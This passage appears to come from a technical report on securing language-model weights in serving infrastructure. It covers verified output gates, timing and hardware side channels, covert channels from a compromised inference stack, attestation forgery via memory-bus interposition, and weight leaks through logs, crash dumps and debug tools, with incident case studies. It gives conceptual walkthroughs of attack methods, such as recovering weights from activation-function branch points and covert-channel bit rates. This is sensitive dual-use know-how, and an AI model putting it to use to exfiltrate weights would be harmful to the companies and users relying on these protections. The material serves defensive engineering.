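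The first property means that the weights can affect what customers see only through u, so it is a form of intransitive noninterference. The second means that customers learn at most B bits about the weights, even if an intruder chooses u. Neither property involves matrices or attention heads, so the gate's proof doesn't need a model of the accelerator's arithmetic.

A gate can be a simple program that accepts only a list of token numbers and a stop reason from a fixed set, turns the tokens into text itself, checks which account made the request, enforces a quota and sends the reply. Accepting token numbers instead of text prevents the inference software from adding invisible characters or extra fields. The gate could run in one seL4 partition, with the network driver in another and the inference software in a third.

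| | Whole serving path | Output gate |
|---|---|---|
| Code to verify | Host software, driver, firmware and numerical kernels | The gate, the kernel beneath it and the code that confines the accelerator |
| Property | Customers see the permitted reply and nothing more | Weights can leave only through the gate, in limited amounts |
| An intruder replaces the inference software | The theorem no longer applies | The theorem still applies |
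| The company installs a faster numerical kernel | Part of the proof needs redoing | The proof stays valid |
| A bug puts secret text in the answer | The proof fails if the specification forbids it | The gate sends the text |

The last row shows a serious weakness of the gate. In OpenAI's July incident, hidden reasoning came back as ordinary answer text, and a gate would have let it through. A whole-path proof could have exposed the mistake if the specification required the server to reject reasoning from another conversation.

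A company may be able to get some of this protection without verifying the accelerator. It could verify the host code that decides which data the model receives and which account gets the result, and treat the accelerator as an unknown function, as Komodo does with enclave programs. The proof could then show that hidden reasoning never enters the wrong conversation. It couldn't show that customers are fully separated when the accelerator processes their requests together, because the unknown function would take all their prompts as input and might mix them.

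The gate is clearly the better place to start when protecting weights against an intruder. A whole-path proof takes much more work and applies only while the verified software is running. The gate's guarantee is weaker, but it still holds after the failure a company should fear most. Judging by the precedents, a small team could probably prove it within a few years at most. Amazon made a similar choice when it separated the isolation code from the rest of its hypervisor and verified only that code.

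The gate's proof holds only if there is no other way out, which is hard to ensure. Large models run on many accelerators, which often exchange data over their own high-speed links without involving the host processor. Servers also commonly have a management controller, a small separate computer with a network connection that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. None of this traffic passes through a gate on the host. The company therefore has to place the gate where the whole cluster connects to the outside world, and either remove every other connection or give it its own gate.

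## Timing and hardware channels that the proof leaves out

Even if every network connection has a gate, information can leave a weight server through effects other than messages. Suppose the toy service that returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ saves time by skipping zero weights. A customer sends (1, 1, 1) to one server with weights (6, 0, 0) and another with weights (1, 2, 3). Both reply 6, but if each multiplication takes a microsecond, the first server takes 1 microsecond and the second takes 3. A customer with a good enough clock can tell them apart, so the service violates conditional noninterference once the view includes arrival times.

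A functional proof misses timing channels because it models the system as a state machine that doesn't record how long each step takes. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges this about seL4, whose verification "has no concept of time" and so supports no claim about timing channels.

The hardware models used in these proofs usually omit caches and speculation, which both affect timing. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, so a second read of the same data is quicker than the first. With speculation, the processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. Caches and speculation change how long a program takes, and sometimes how long other programs on the same chip take, without changing what the program computes.

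### Weights, architecture and users' text

Many published attacks on language-model services recover no weights. *Whisper Leak* (2025), for example, classifies the topic of a prompt from the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets. Such leaks matter a great deal to customers, but the secret is the prompt, so covering them requires a specification that compares two runs with different prompts and the same weights.

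Other attacks reveal a model's architecture (its layers and their sizes). *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack that runs a spy program on the same processor chip as the victim's network. Matrix libraries split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The block size is public, so an attacker who counts the blocks can estimate the size of the matrix. If blocks have 64 rows and the attacker counts 8 of them, the matrix has between 449 and 512 rows. For VGG, an image classifier, the attack narrowed more than 10³⁵ possible architectures down to 16. It worked on ordinary processors, not accelerators.

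In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used only a customer account to infer part of a model's architecture from its reply times. A service that caches prompts replies faster to a new prompt that begins with the same text as a cached one. If the two prompts end differently, the speedup occurs only in decoder-only transformers, which process each token using only the tokens before it. The researchers sent OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small pairs of prompts with the same beginning and different endings. The reply to the second prompt tended to arrive faster, which was evidence that the model was decoder-only, a fact OpenAI had not made public. They detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers, so a fast reply could also reveal what another customer had recently asked. At least five providers made changes after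 hearing of the results.

Replies already give away a model's approximate size, so most companies can reasonably treat the architecture as public. For a neighbour on shared hardware, the two-run test then becomes

view(w, q) = view(w′, q) whenever w and w′ have the same shape

This is much easier to satisfy than the full test, because the running time of most matrix arithmetic depends on the shape of the matrices and very little on the numbers in them.

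### Neighbours on data-centre accelerators

Customers who rent separate GPUs in one machine share the memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had one GPU repeatedly read its own data and timed the reads. The reads slowed down while a language model on another GPU was writing to main memory. The slowdown lasted longer when the model's reply was longer, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For models whose refusals are shorter than their answers, the length of the slowdown also revealed whether the model had refused, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. The attack only works when the victim moves data to main memory continuously. The researchers measured no leak from a production set-up with short bursts of traffic, and the complete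 attack failed on about a third of new victim processes.

NVIDIA's GH200 chip can run several customers' jobs in partitions that are supposed to be isolated. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that the partitions share the counters that trigger data transfers from main memory to the GPU. By timing these transfers, a spy in one partition could use a classifier to tell which of 20 language models another partition was running, with about 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. NVIDIA told them it did not consider this a security issue, partly because the leak was coarse.

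NVIDIA's answer is fair for weights when a spy works alone. *CloakLM* likewise describes timing attacks on shared components as limited to coarse properties such as size or architecture. But the answer doesn't work for an intruder who controls the inference software and has an accomplice in the next partition. The intruder can create delays on purpose, and the accomplice can read them as bits and send them out over an ordinary customer's network connection. No gate on the weight server would count those bits. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reached 15,500 bits per second this way, with about 5% errors. At that rate, one pair of partitions would take 16 years to send a terabyte of weights, but a thousand pairs working in parallel would take six days. The equivalent channel in Song and colleagues' work carried 20 bits per second, so one pair would take more than 12,000 years.

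Some GPUs have leaked data more directly, by leaving it in memory for the next program. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a program of fewer than ten lines could read what another user's job had left in the fast local memory of certain AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. On one AMD card, a single query to a model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's reply accurately. The output layer's weights were too large to steal in full, so the attack relied on the victim using a model whose weights anyone could download. NVIDIA said its devices were not affected.

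*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that read a model's weights. It uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. The attacker used these flips to corrupt the tables that control access to GPU memory, and could then read all of it, including the weights of a language model running on the same GPU. The researchers used the weights only to identify which open model family they came from, but the same access would expose the weights of a company's secret model. A proof of memory isolation assumes that bits stay as the software left them, so the attack violates the proof's assumption without contradicting the theorem.

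### Recovering weights from the arithmetic

A processor can also reveal weights through the way it computes with them. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a small network inside an Intel SGX enclave. The attacker fully controls the operating system and can interrupt the enclave after every instruction to see which memory pages it used. The network called a standard routine for the exponential function, which follows different paths for different inputs, including one that begins when the input reaches about 88.72.

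Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by a secret weight and passes the result to this routine. The attacker raises x slowly and sees the path change at x = 29.57. The weight is therefore 88.72 / 29.57, or about 3.00. If the neuron has more inputs and a constant term, the attacker needs to find more of these switching points. Spielman and colleagues recovered every first-layer weight of a network with 11 inputs to within 1% on average, using about 20 queries per weight after calibration.

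Attackers with physical access can measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which depend partly on how many bits change inside it. They guess a weight, predict the signal for several known inputs and compare it with what they measured. If the weight is 3, the inputs 1, 3 and 5 give the products 3, 9 and 15, which contain 2, 2 and 4 ones in binary. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, which contain 2, 4 and 3 ones. A signal that is low, low and then high suggests that the weight is 3. Real signals are very noisy, so the attacker has to average over many measurements, called traces.

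*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) did this on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the matrix units that large models use, and tested it from a distance.

| Study | Target | Result | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Image classifier on a Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million |
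| *BarraCUDA* | Image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Small test network on a Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights of one layer | A few hundred thousand or fewer |
| *Kraken* | Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090, 1 metre away through glass | Correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th for three test weights | 2 million |

The last result is limited because the attackers assumed they already knew the seven preceding weights in each calculation, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They also describe the long-range attack as not yet practical.

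The number of weights is also a serious obstacle. Once the traces were ready, the attack in *BarraCUDA* needed about six minutes of computing per 16-bit weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would take over 11 million years on one machine, or about 11 years on a million machines.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) also found that copying a neural network takes far more traces than recovering an encryption key, even with noise-free measurements. In their simulations, recovering a key took fewer than ten traces. Copying an 8-layer image classifier took 5,000, an 11-layer one took 20,000, and for a 21-layer one even 200,000 weren't enough. This is largely because the data varies less and less in deeper layers, leaving the attacker less to correlate with, and because rounding in long sums makes different weights produce identical results. With realistic noise,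 the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. These figures are for copies that only had to match the original's accuracy, and exact recovery was harder.

No published attack is known to have recovered a large language model from the emissions of a data-centre accelerator. A company should still not rely on the lack of a known attack when protecting a small adapter, which has far fewer weights to recover and may contain most of what makes a customised model valuable.

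### Memory buses and forged attestations

Confidential computing encrypts data in a server's main memory, but someone with physical access can still attach a device to the memory wires. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for current DDR5 memory for under $1,000, using parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

The attack exploits deterministic encryption. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times. An attacker who knows some of the data can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and look up the rest. The attack worked even against a constant-time signing routine, which is written so that its timing doesn't depend on the key.

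The most valuable thing the researchers extracted was an attestation key. An attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that a machine is running the expected software with its protections on. With the key, the researchers could sign false attestations for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU jobs with no protection. A company that sends its decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation could therefore send it to a thief, who would get every weight without doing any arithmetic on traces.

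Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD plans no mitigation (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). The best available defence is probably for the company to list the individual processors it knows to be in guarded buildings and release keys only to those.

Encryption also leaves some accelerator activity visible to the host. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, it covers bulk copies from the host, the command channel and traffic between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, found that the host could follow the status of commands through a shared buffer, and that timing might reveal the size of transfers.

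### Constant-time arithmetic

Code is constant-time if secrets never affect which instructions it runs, which addresses it reads, or the inputs of any instruction whose duration varies. Dense matrix multiplication is nearly constant-time without any special effort. To multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a vector, a program performs 16,777,216 multiplications in a fixed order, whatever the weights are.

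The leaks tend to come from shortcuts, such as skipping zeros, and from the code around the matrix multiplications, such as an exponential routine with several execution paths. Programmers can remove both with a modest amount of extra work. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to protect, because the router's weights help decide which experts process each token and therefore which addresses the accelerator reads. Running every expert for every token would hide the choice, but a model that normally uses 8 of 256 experts would then do 32 times as much expert computation.

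Even a fixed sequence of multiplications can vary in speed, because the numbers being multiplied affect how much power the chip uses. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size on an NVIDIA A100 and saw power vary by up to 67% depending on the matrices' contents. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that random values also ran about 4% slower than fixed ones in this comparison, with the chip close to its power limit. It contrasts this with a 2024 study that avoided the limit and found running times equal to within microseconds, although power still varied by nearly 40%. The slowdown probably happens because the chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Running the chip at a fixed clock speed safely below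 the limit should prevent this, but makes the service slower.

### Time protection and its proofs

Constant-time code protects only the program that uses it. *Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) argues that operating systems should prevent timing leaks in general, just as they stop programs from reading each other's memory, and presents a prototype built into seL4. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the large caches, clears the small ones whenever it switches partitions, and makes every switch take the same time.

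The fixed switching time is necessary because the time taken to clear a cache can leak information. On the toy machine, step 2 would have to clear the cache as well as the register r. Suppose this takes 3 microseconds if the server changed little data and 9 if it changed a lot. The neighbour starts 6 microseconds later in the second case, and learns something about w from the delay. If the kernel always waits until 10 microseconds have passed, the neighbour starts at the same moment in both cases.

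A proof of this doesn't need to calculate how long anything takes. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalises time protection so that researchers can connect it to seL4's existing proofs. It treats a step's duration as an unknown function of the hardware state that the duration depends on. If that state is the same in two runs, the duration must be the same too. The proof can therefore reason about stored data instead of time, and the unwinding argument works again.

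The proof depends on a contract under which the hardware lets the kernel clear or divide every piece of state that affects timing. When the 2023 paper appeared, nobody had yet proved that seL4 was free of timing channels, and processors at the time lacked some of the mechanisms the kernel needed. Accelerators would need a similar contract covering, for instance, the shared counters in the GH200.

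Speculation requires a more detailed contract. Suppose trusted code reads entry i of a table only after checking that i is within the table. If the processor predicts that the check will succeed, it may read past the end, find part of a secret there, and use it as the address for another read. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the second read leaves a trace in the cache that an attacker can detect by timing. A hardware-software contract lists everything the processor may expose in this way, such as the addresses of all reads, including speculative ones. Programmers prove that secrets don't affect anything on the list, and chip designers prove that the processor exposes nothing else. No manufacturer is known to have published the second proof for a large server processor.

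An output gate can avoid most of this problem if it runs on a separate processor. The gate needs only token numbers and account records, so the weights never have to be in that processor's memory, where speculative execution could expose them. The gate might also be small enough for a circuit-level proof like Parfait's, which would cover its timing too.

The easiest way to deal with neighbouring tenants is to use dedicated machines, which removes both the spy and the accomplice but leaves capacity idle when demand is low. If that costs too much, a company can at least separate tenants by memory controller. In Song and colleagues' tests, this reduced the victim's effect on the spy's read times from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one.

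### What padding costs

Dedicated hardware doesn't help against anyone who watches replies arrive over the network. The gate can limit what they learn by holding each finished reply until a scheduled time. Suppose replies take up to 16 seconds to compute, with all durations equally likely, and an eavesdropper can't read the replies but can time them to the millisecond.

| When the gate sends the reply | Distinguishable times | Most the eavesdropper learns per reply | Average wait |
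|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is ready | 16,000 | 14 bits | 8 seconds |
| At the next whole second | 16 | 4 bits | 8.5 seconds |
| At 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds | 4 | 2 bits | 10 seconds |
| Always at 16 seconds | 1 | 0 bits | 16 seconds |

Removing the first 10 bits of timing information adds half a second of delay, but removing the last 2 adds six seconds, so a company should probably accept a small leak. Even if an intruder deliberately used the four sending times to send data, a million replies a day would leak 250 kilobytes, and leaking a terabyte would take about 11,000 years.

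The customer who receives the reply can also see its token count, so the sending time can depend on that count without revealing anything more. In the sample policy, the customer learns only the count rounded up to the next hundred, so the schedule must use the rounded count too, for example by allowing 3 seconds per hundred tokens. Otherwise, the sending time will reveal the exact count.

Streaming makes the problem much worse because every token has its own arrival time. An intruder who can delay each token by a whole number of milliseconds from 0 to 15 can send 4 extra bits with each, or 2,000 bits in a reply of 500 tokens. Sending tokens at a steady rate prevents this until a token is late. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a paper on hiding cache hits, cites an older technique for handling late events, called predictive mitigation. In a simple version, the gate starts by sending a token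 every 10 milliseconds and doubles the interval whenever one isn't ready. After ten doublings, the interval exceeds 10 seconds, and no more tokens should be late. In a million tokens, the observer learns only where at most ten misses occurred. Each position takes about 20 bits to specify, so the misses reveal around 200 bits instead of 4 million. But a few slow tokens make the service slow for everyone until somebody resets the interval, and each reset allows another 200 bits.

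Servers also process several customers' requests in one batch, so a long request can delay the others. Returning all the responses together hides which request was slow, but the delay still reveals that one of them was, unless the server also returns each batch on a fixed schedule.

Padding conflicts with prompt caching, which is useful because it makes some replies start sooner. Giving each customer a separate cache stops customers from learning about one another but loses the savings on text they share. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and disguises the timing only when it detects a pattern of requests that looks like probing.

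### Writing an exclusion that a reviewer can test

"Side channels are out of scope" is a poor exclusion because no test result could contradict it. A better one names the channel, the observer and the condition that makes the exclusion reasonable, so that a reviewer can check whether the condition holds. Some channels don't need excluding at all. The sample policy left out arrival times, but its writer could add them to the customer's view along with this rule:

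sending timeᵢ = acceptance timeᵢ + 3 seconds × ⌈cᵢ/100⌉

The upper limit then covers timing, because the schedule depends only on the rounded token count, which the policy already releases. The policy must also define what happens to a late reply. For example, the company could send it at the next multiple of 3 seconds and record that it was late.

| Channel | What the specification states | What the reviewer does |
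|---|---|---|
| Arrival times | Replies follow the schedule to within 1 millisecond | Times replies from servers with different weights |
| Shared caches, counters and memory controllers | Excluded, because no other customer's code runs on the machine | Tries to start a second customer's job there |
| Leftover accelerator memory | The server clears it between jobs | Fills it with a known value, then looks for that value from another job |
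| Speculation in the gate | Excluded for weights, because the gate's processor never holds them | Inspects the gate's memory and connections |
| Memory bus and emissions | Excluded, because only named staff can reach the machines | Compares processor identities with the approved list and inspects the seals |

To test arrival times, the reviewer needs two sets of weights with the same shape, such as the trained model and a file of zeros, which is likely to expose skipped multiplications and differences in power. The two would normally write different replies, so the test software has to force both to produce the same recorded tokens. Gu and colleagues' audit supplies a suitable method for comparing the times. They collected 250 timings under each of two conditions, in random order, and measured the largest gap D between the two cumulative distributions. If the conditions really are the same,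 the probability of a gap at least that large in a given direction is roughly

exp(−nD²)

where n is the number of timings in each set. They reported a difference only if this probability was below 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings, D has to reach 0.27, so the test can miss a substantial leak. With a million, 0.0043 is enough.

A pass therefore means only that, under the test conditions, any leak was too small to detect with that number of timings. The specification should fix the conditions and the number of timings in advance. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of prompt-cache leaks depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware, so a test on an idle machine could easily give the wrong result. Leaks of the weights are probably easiest to detect on a fully loaded accelerator near its power limit.

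## Logs, telemetry, crash dumps and debugging tools

The engineers who run a weight server also collect data from it, including logs, performance measurements and copies of memory from failed programs, and sometimes pass it on to suppliers. The sample policy's upper limit covers only what the customer sees, so a server could satisfy it while writing all its weights to a log store. An output gate may not prevent this, because the log store may be on the same side of the gate as the weights.

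| Path | What it can carry | Who receives it | What a reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory dump | Weights still in host memory, decryption keys | Engineers, crash-reporting services | Crashes a test server and looks for new files |
| GPU memory dump | All the weights on that accelerator | Engineers, sometimes the chip's maker | Triggers a fault in a GPU program |
| Profilers and performance counters | Matrix sizes, and hints about values where the code takes shortcuts | Performance engineers | Tries to start a profiler in production |
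| Debug ports | Potentially everything on the chip | Anyone who can reach the connector | Attaches a debugger |
| Verbose logs of tensors or activations | Weights, or enough data to calculate them | Everyone with access to the log store | Turns on the most detailed logging |
| Error traces | Fragments of memory, addresses, keys | Developers, sometimes customers | Sends malformed requests |
| Checkpoints and disk caches | Whole copies of the model, stored activations | Anyone who can read the disk or its backups | Lists large files on every disk |
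| Monitoring agents | Whatever the agent has permission to read | The monitoring company | Checks the agent's permissions and connections |
| Support bundles | Any of the logs and dumps above | The supplier | Generates a bundle and unpacks it |
| Remote shells | Everything | Whoever holds the credentials | Tries to log in, including with emergency accounts |

A memory dump is far larger than anything a customer receives. Suppose a company spreads a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per weight, over eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A full dump of one accelerator contains an eighth of the model, or 125 gigabytes of weights. If each accelerator accounts for 2,000 output tokens per second, it produces about 173 million tokens a day, or 700 megabytes of text. The 192-gigabyte dump is about 280 times larger. Even an intruder who chose every token would need almost a year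 to send the same weights through the replies, while a 10-gigabit network link could carry the whole dump in under three minutes.

A log of a layer's inputs and outputs can reveal the layer's weights even if it contains none of them, because each input-output pair gives linear equations for the weights. Ignoring rounding errors, 4,096 linearly independent inputs, with their outputs, determine a weight matrix with 4,096 columns. Each token that passes through the layer supplies one pair, so a log of activations from a single long conversation may be enough.

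Decryption keys are the other exception to judging a leak by its size. A 32-byte key fits on one line of a log, and a thief who already has the encrypted weight file needs only that key to decrypt the weights.

### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

The best-known case of a secret supposedly escaping in a crash dump is much less certain than it first seemed. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, got into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group had forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

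Microsoft explained the theft that September in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). By its account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a dump of its memory. The software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which operations finish, left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and a scan for credentials missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but it called this the most probable route.

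In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft also said that by calling the dump's move consistent with its standard process, it had meant only that no rule prohibited the move at the time. It still thought that operational errors had probably let key material leave the signing environment, and that the group had accessed it in a debugging environment.

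The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised its September account was inaccurate soon after publishing it, but it published the correction four months later, after repeated questions from the board.

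Microsoft worked through 46 hypotheses without settling on one, so the case is evidence that a theft can be hard to reconstruct, but not that a crash dump leaked a key. A company with valuable weights should record who creates, moves, opens and deletes each dump, and keep those records for years. Microsoft now prohibits staff from taking such dumps out of production, which is a sensible rule for weight servers too.

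Removing every log would be a mistake, though, because some logs help detect intrusions. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written for a mailbox-access log available only with a premium licence. A weight server can similarly record who opened which file without recording the file's contents.

### Memory leaks in inference software

Inference software can also leak memory without anyone requesting a dump. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. An attacker uploads a model file that declares a much larger table of weights than it contains. When Ollama converts the file to a lower precision, it reads past the end of the supplied data and copies whatever comes next in memory into the new model. The attacker then sends the new model to another server using Ollama's ordinary publishing feature.

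The attack on Ollama servers took three requests and no password. It could expose users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables, which often hold access keys. Cyera, a security company, counted about 300,000 Ollama servers reachable from the internet. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw, according to the vulnerability record quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). Cyera doesn't list model weights among the data the attack could expose, and most people use Ollama for models that anyone can download. But the data left through a maintenance feature, so a specification that covered only replies to prompts would have missed this leak.

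Two other flaws began with error messages. In NVIDIA's Triton server, an oversized request produced an error that included the name of a private block of shared memory. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security firm Wiz, explains that an attacker could give this name back to Triton through a public feature meant for customers' own shared memory. Triton didn't check who owned the block, so the attacker could read and change the server's internal data and potentially take over the machine. Wiz, which found the chain of flaws, lists model theft as a possible result but doesn't report that anyone stole a model this way. NVIDIA released a patch in August 2025.

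The serving program vLLM returned an error containing a memory address when a customer sent an invalid image. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses to hinder attacks, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that this leak reduced the number of possible addresses from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine the leak with a separate flaw in an image decoder to run code on the server.

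That error revealed only about 29 bits, none of them about the weights. A limit on how many bits may leak about the weights would have allowed it, even though it helped attackers towards full control of the machine. The specification should therefore also treat keys, memory addresses and internal names as secrets that may never be released. In the two-run test, two servers with different memory layouts should then look the same to every customer.

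vLLM's developers responded by writing a function that deletes addresses from error text, and they applied it in four places. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists five places that still returned the original text in late May 2026. One of them was in code that developers had added six days after the first fix. Cleaning up free text works only if every programmer remembers to do it on every path, and only if the search pattern recognises every form the secret can take. The fixed error codes in the sample policy avoid both problems.

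### Confidential systems and their debug modes

Apple has published the strictest rules for operational data at a large AI service. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that run Apple's larger models for iPhones and other devices. These servers have no remote shell, no interactive debugger and no general-purpose logging system. Logs and measurements may leave a server only if Apple has specified them in advance, given them a fixed structure and audited them. Each reboot also replaces the encryption key for the server's data volume, which makes anything left there unreadable.

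Outsiders can check part of this because Apple released the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the ban on privileged access there covers everything from the firmware to the applications. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

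These rules make outages harder to handle. Apple's engineers can't log in to a failing server or load extra diagnostic software, even in a severe incident. If they need a measurement that nobody planned for, they presumably have to write, review and release new software first. By then the fault may have disappeared, and a reboot may have erased data about it.

Private Cloud Compute protects users' data rather than Apple's weights. A log of average weight values would contain no user data, so a company that copied Apple's rules to protect its own weights would have to add weights to the secrets that reviewers look for.

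AWS lets developers debug its Nitro Enclaves, but an enclave's attestation shows when it is in debug mode. The attestation normally contains measurements, which are short codes computed from the software the enclave runs. According to AWS, these measurements are all zeros if someone starts the enclave in debug mode or attaches a console to it. A key service will then refuse to send the decryption key if it requires the exact measurements of the production software, but will send it if it checks only that the attestation is genuine. A reviewer can test the key service by starting an enclave in debug mode and requesting the key.

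Developers can therefore watch the enclave run only when it doesn't have the real weights. A production enclave also loses all its data when it shuts down, so a crash leaves little to examine. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* recommends keeping error messages as generic as possible, but acknowledges that an application's users need some way to trace errors. The security firm also warns developers to assume that an attacker who compromises anything inside an enclave controls all of it, which is a good reason to keep third-party monitoring agents out.

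*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes similar restrictions on accelerators. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the server's management controller can see only general information about the card's health. The JTAG debug port is off, and so are the performance counters, because they can reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Performance engineers therefore have to study slow programs in developer mode, although the problem may not appear there. The key service should check which mode a GPU is in before it releases the key to real weights.

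### Dumps without the weights

The simplest way to deal with dumps is to disable them. If engineers need dumps, they can exclude the memory most likely to hold secrets. Linux lets a program mark regions that a dump should skip, and NVIDIA's CUDA software can write a small GPU dump that omits the accelerator's memory. But marking a region protects only the data in it. If a programmer copies some weights into an unmarked buffer for a format conversion, a dump will include the copy.

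Crash dumps can contain more if they are encrypted. The server encrypts each dump with a public key, and the company keeps the matching private key offline and requires two managers to approve its use. An intruder who copies the encrypted file from the disk learns little beyond its size. However, the engineer who decrypts the file sees the weights, so they should open it only on an isolated machine. Getting approval and moving the file to that machine could add hours to an urgent investigation.

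A cheaper option is to reproduce failures on a separate machine, using a model with the same matrix shapes but random weights. Engineers can use full dumps, profilers and remote shells there without exposing the trained weights. Most faults in memory allocation, networking and scheduling depend on the matrix shapes and the pattern of requests, so they should appear there too. Numerical faults may not, because a sum that overflows with the trained weights may stay small with random ones. For those, the company would probably need encrypted dumps of a few selected values. It would also need customers' permission to replay their requests on the test machine, or would have to use artificial requests instead.

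The same idea suggests that an engineer should get emergency shell access to a production machine only after the machine has erased its weights and keys and restarted without them. Staff can then still replace parts, check the network and test the disks, but they can't inspect the state that caused the failure.

### Treating every sink as an observer

Engineers call any place that receives operational data a sink. Each sink needs its own observer in the specification, because the people who read the log store aren't the people who receive support bundles. For an observer o, let recₒ(w) be the list of records that the policy lets o receive. The upper limit becomes

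if recₒ(w) = recₒ(w′), then viewₒ(w) = viewₒ(w′)

for all pairs of weights and every list of requests, seeds and faults. The faults are events outside the server's control, such as a power cut or a broken disk, and both runs must have the same ones at the same points. Some observers can also pool what they know. If an engineer at the monitoring company can open a customer account, the condition has to hold for the two views together.

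A permitted record should have a fixed number of fields, and each field should take its value from a fixed list. Most records can then pass the plain two-run test because their values, such as a disk's temperature or a certificate's age, don't depend on the weights. Others do depend on the weights. For example, engineers use a chart of how often each expert runs to balance the load in a mixture-of-experts model, but those frequencies depend directly on the router's weights. The policy should list this chart as a release and require its figures to be rounded.

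### A crash handler, step by step

Suppose the threshold server, which holds a secret w from 0 to 7, crashes whenever a customer sends a word instead of a number. A crash handler sends the customer a fixed error code and writes the server's version, the error type and the processor's register contents to the log store.

If two servers with w = 2 and w = 5 both receive "cat", the customer gets the same code from each, so the customer's view passes the test. The log store receives a register containing 2 from one server and 5 from the other, so its view fails. A proof would not cover this leak if its state machine had no step for crashing, even if it included the log store as an observer. The state machine therefore has to include the crash, the handler and the restart.

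Having the handler blank out the variable w doesn't fix this if the server has already copied w into another register for the comparison. Listing the few things the handler may record is safer than listing everything it must remove. If the handler writes only the version, an error code and the name of the failed component, the two records match.

Suppose the server has a different bug and divides x by w before answering. It crashes when w is 0 and works normally otherwise, so the existence of a crash record reveals whether w is 0. No change to the record's format can prevent this. The developer has to fix the bug, or the policy has to list the crash as a release. Numerical overflow in a language model is similar, since it depends on both the prompt and the weights. Listing the overflow as a release seems reasonable, because the customer will usually notice the failed request anyway.

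For the sample policy, these choices lead to a seventh rule:

7. When a component fails, a separate supervisor program may send the log store one record, containing the version label, the minute of the failure, one of 16 error codes and one of 32 component names. It then erases the failed component's memory and restarts it. No other information about the failure may leave the machine.

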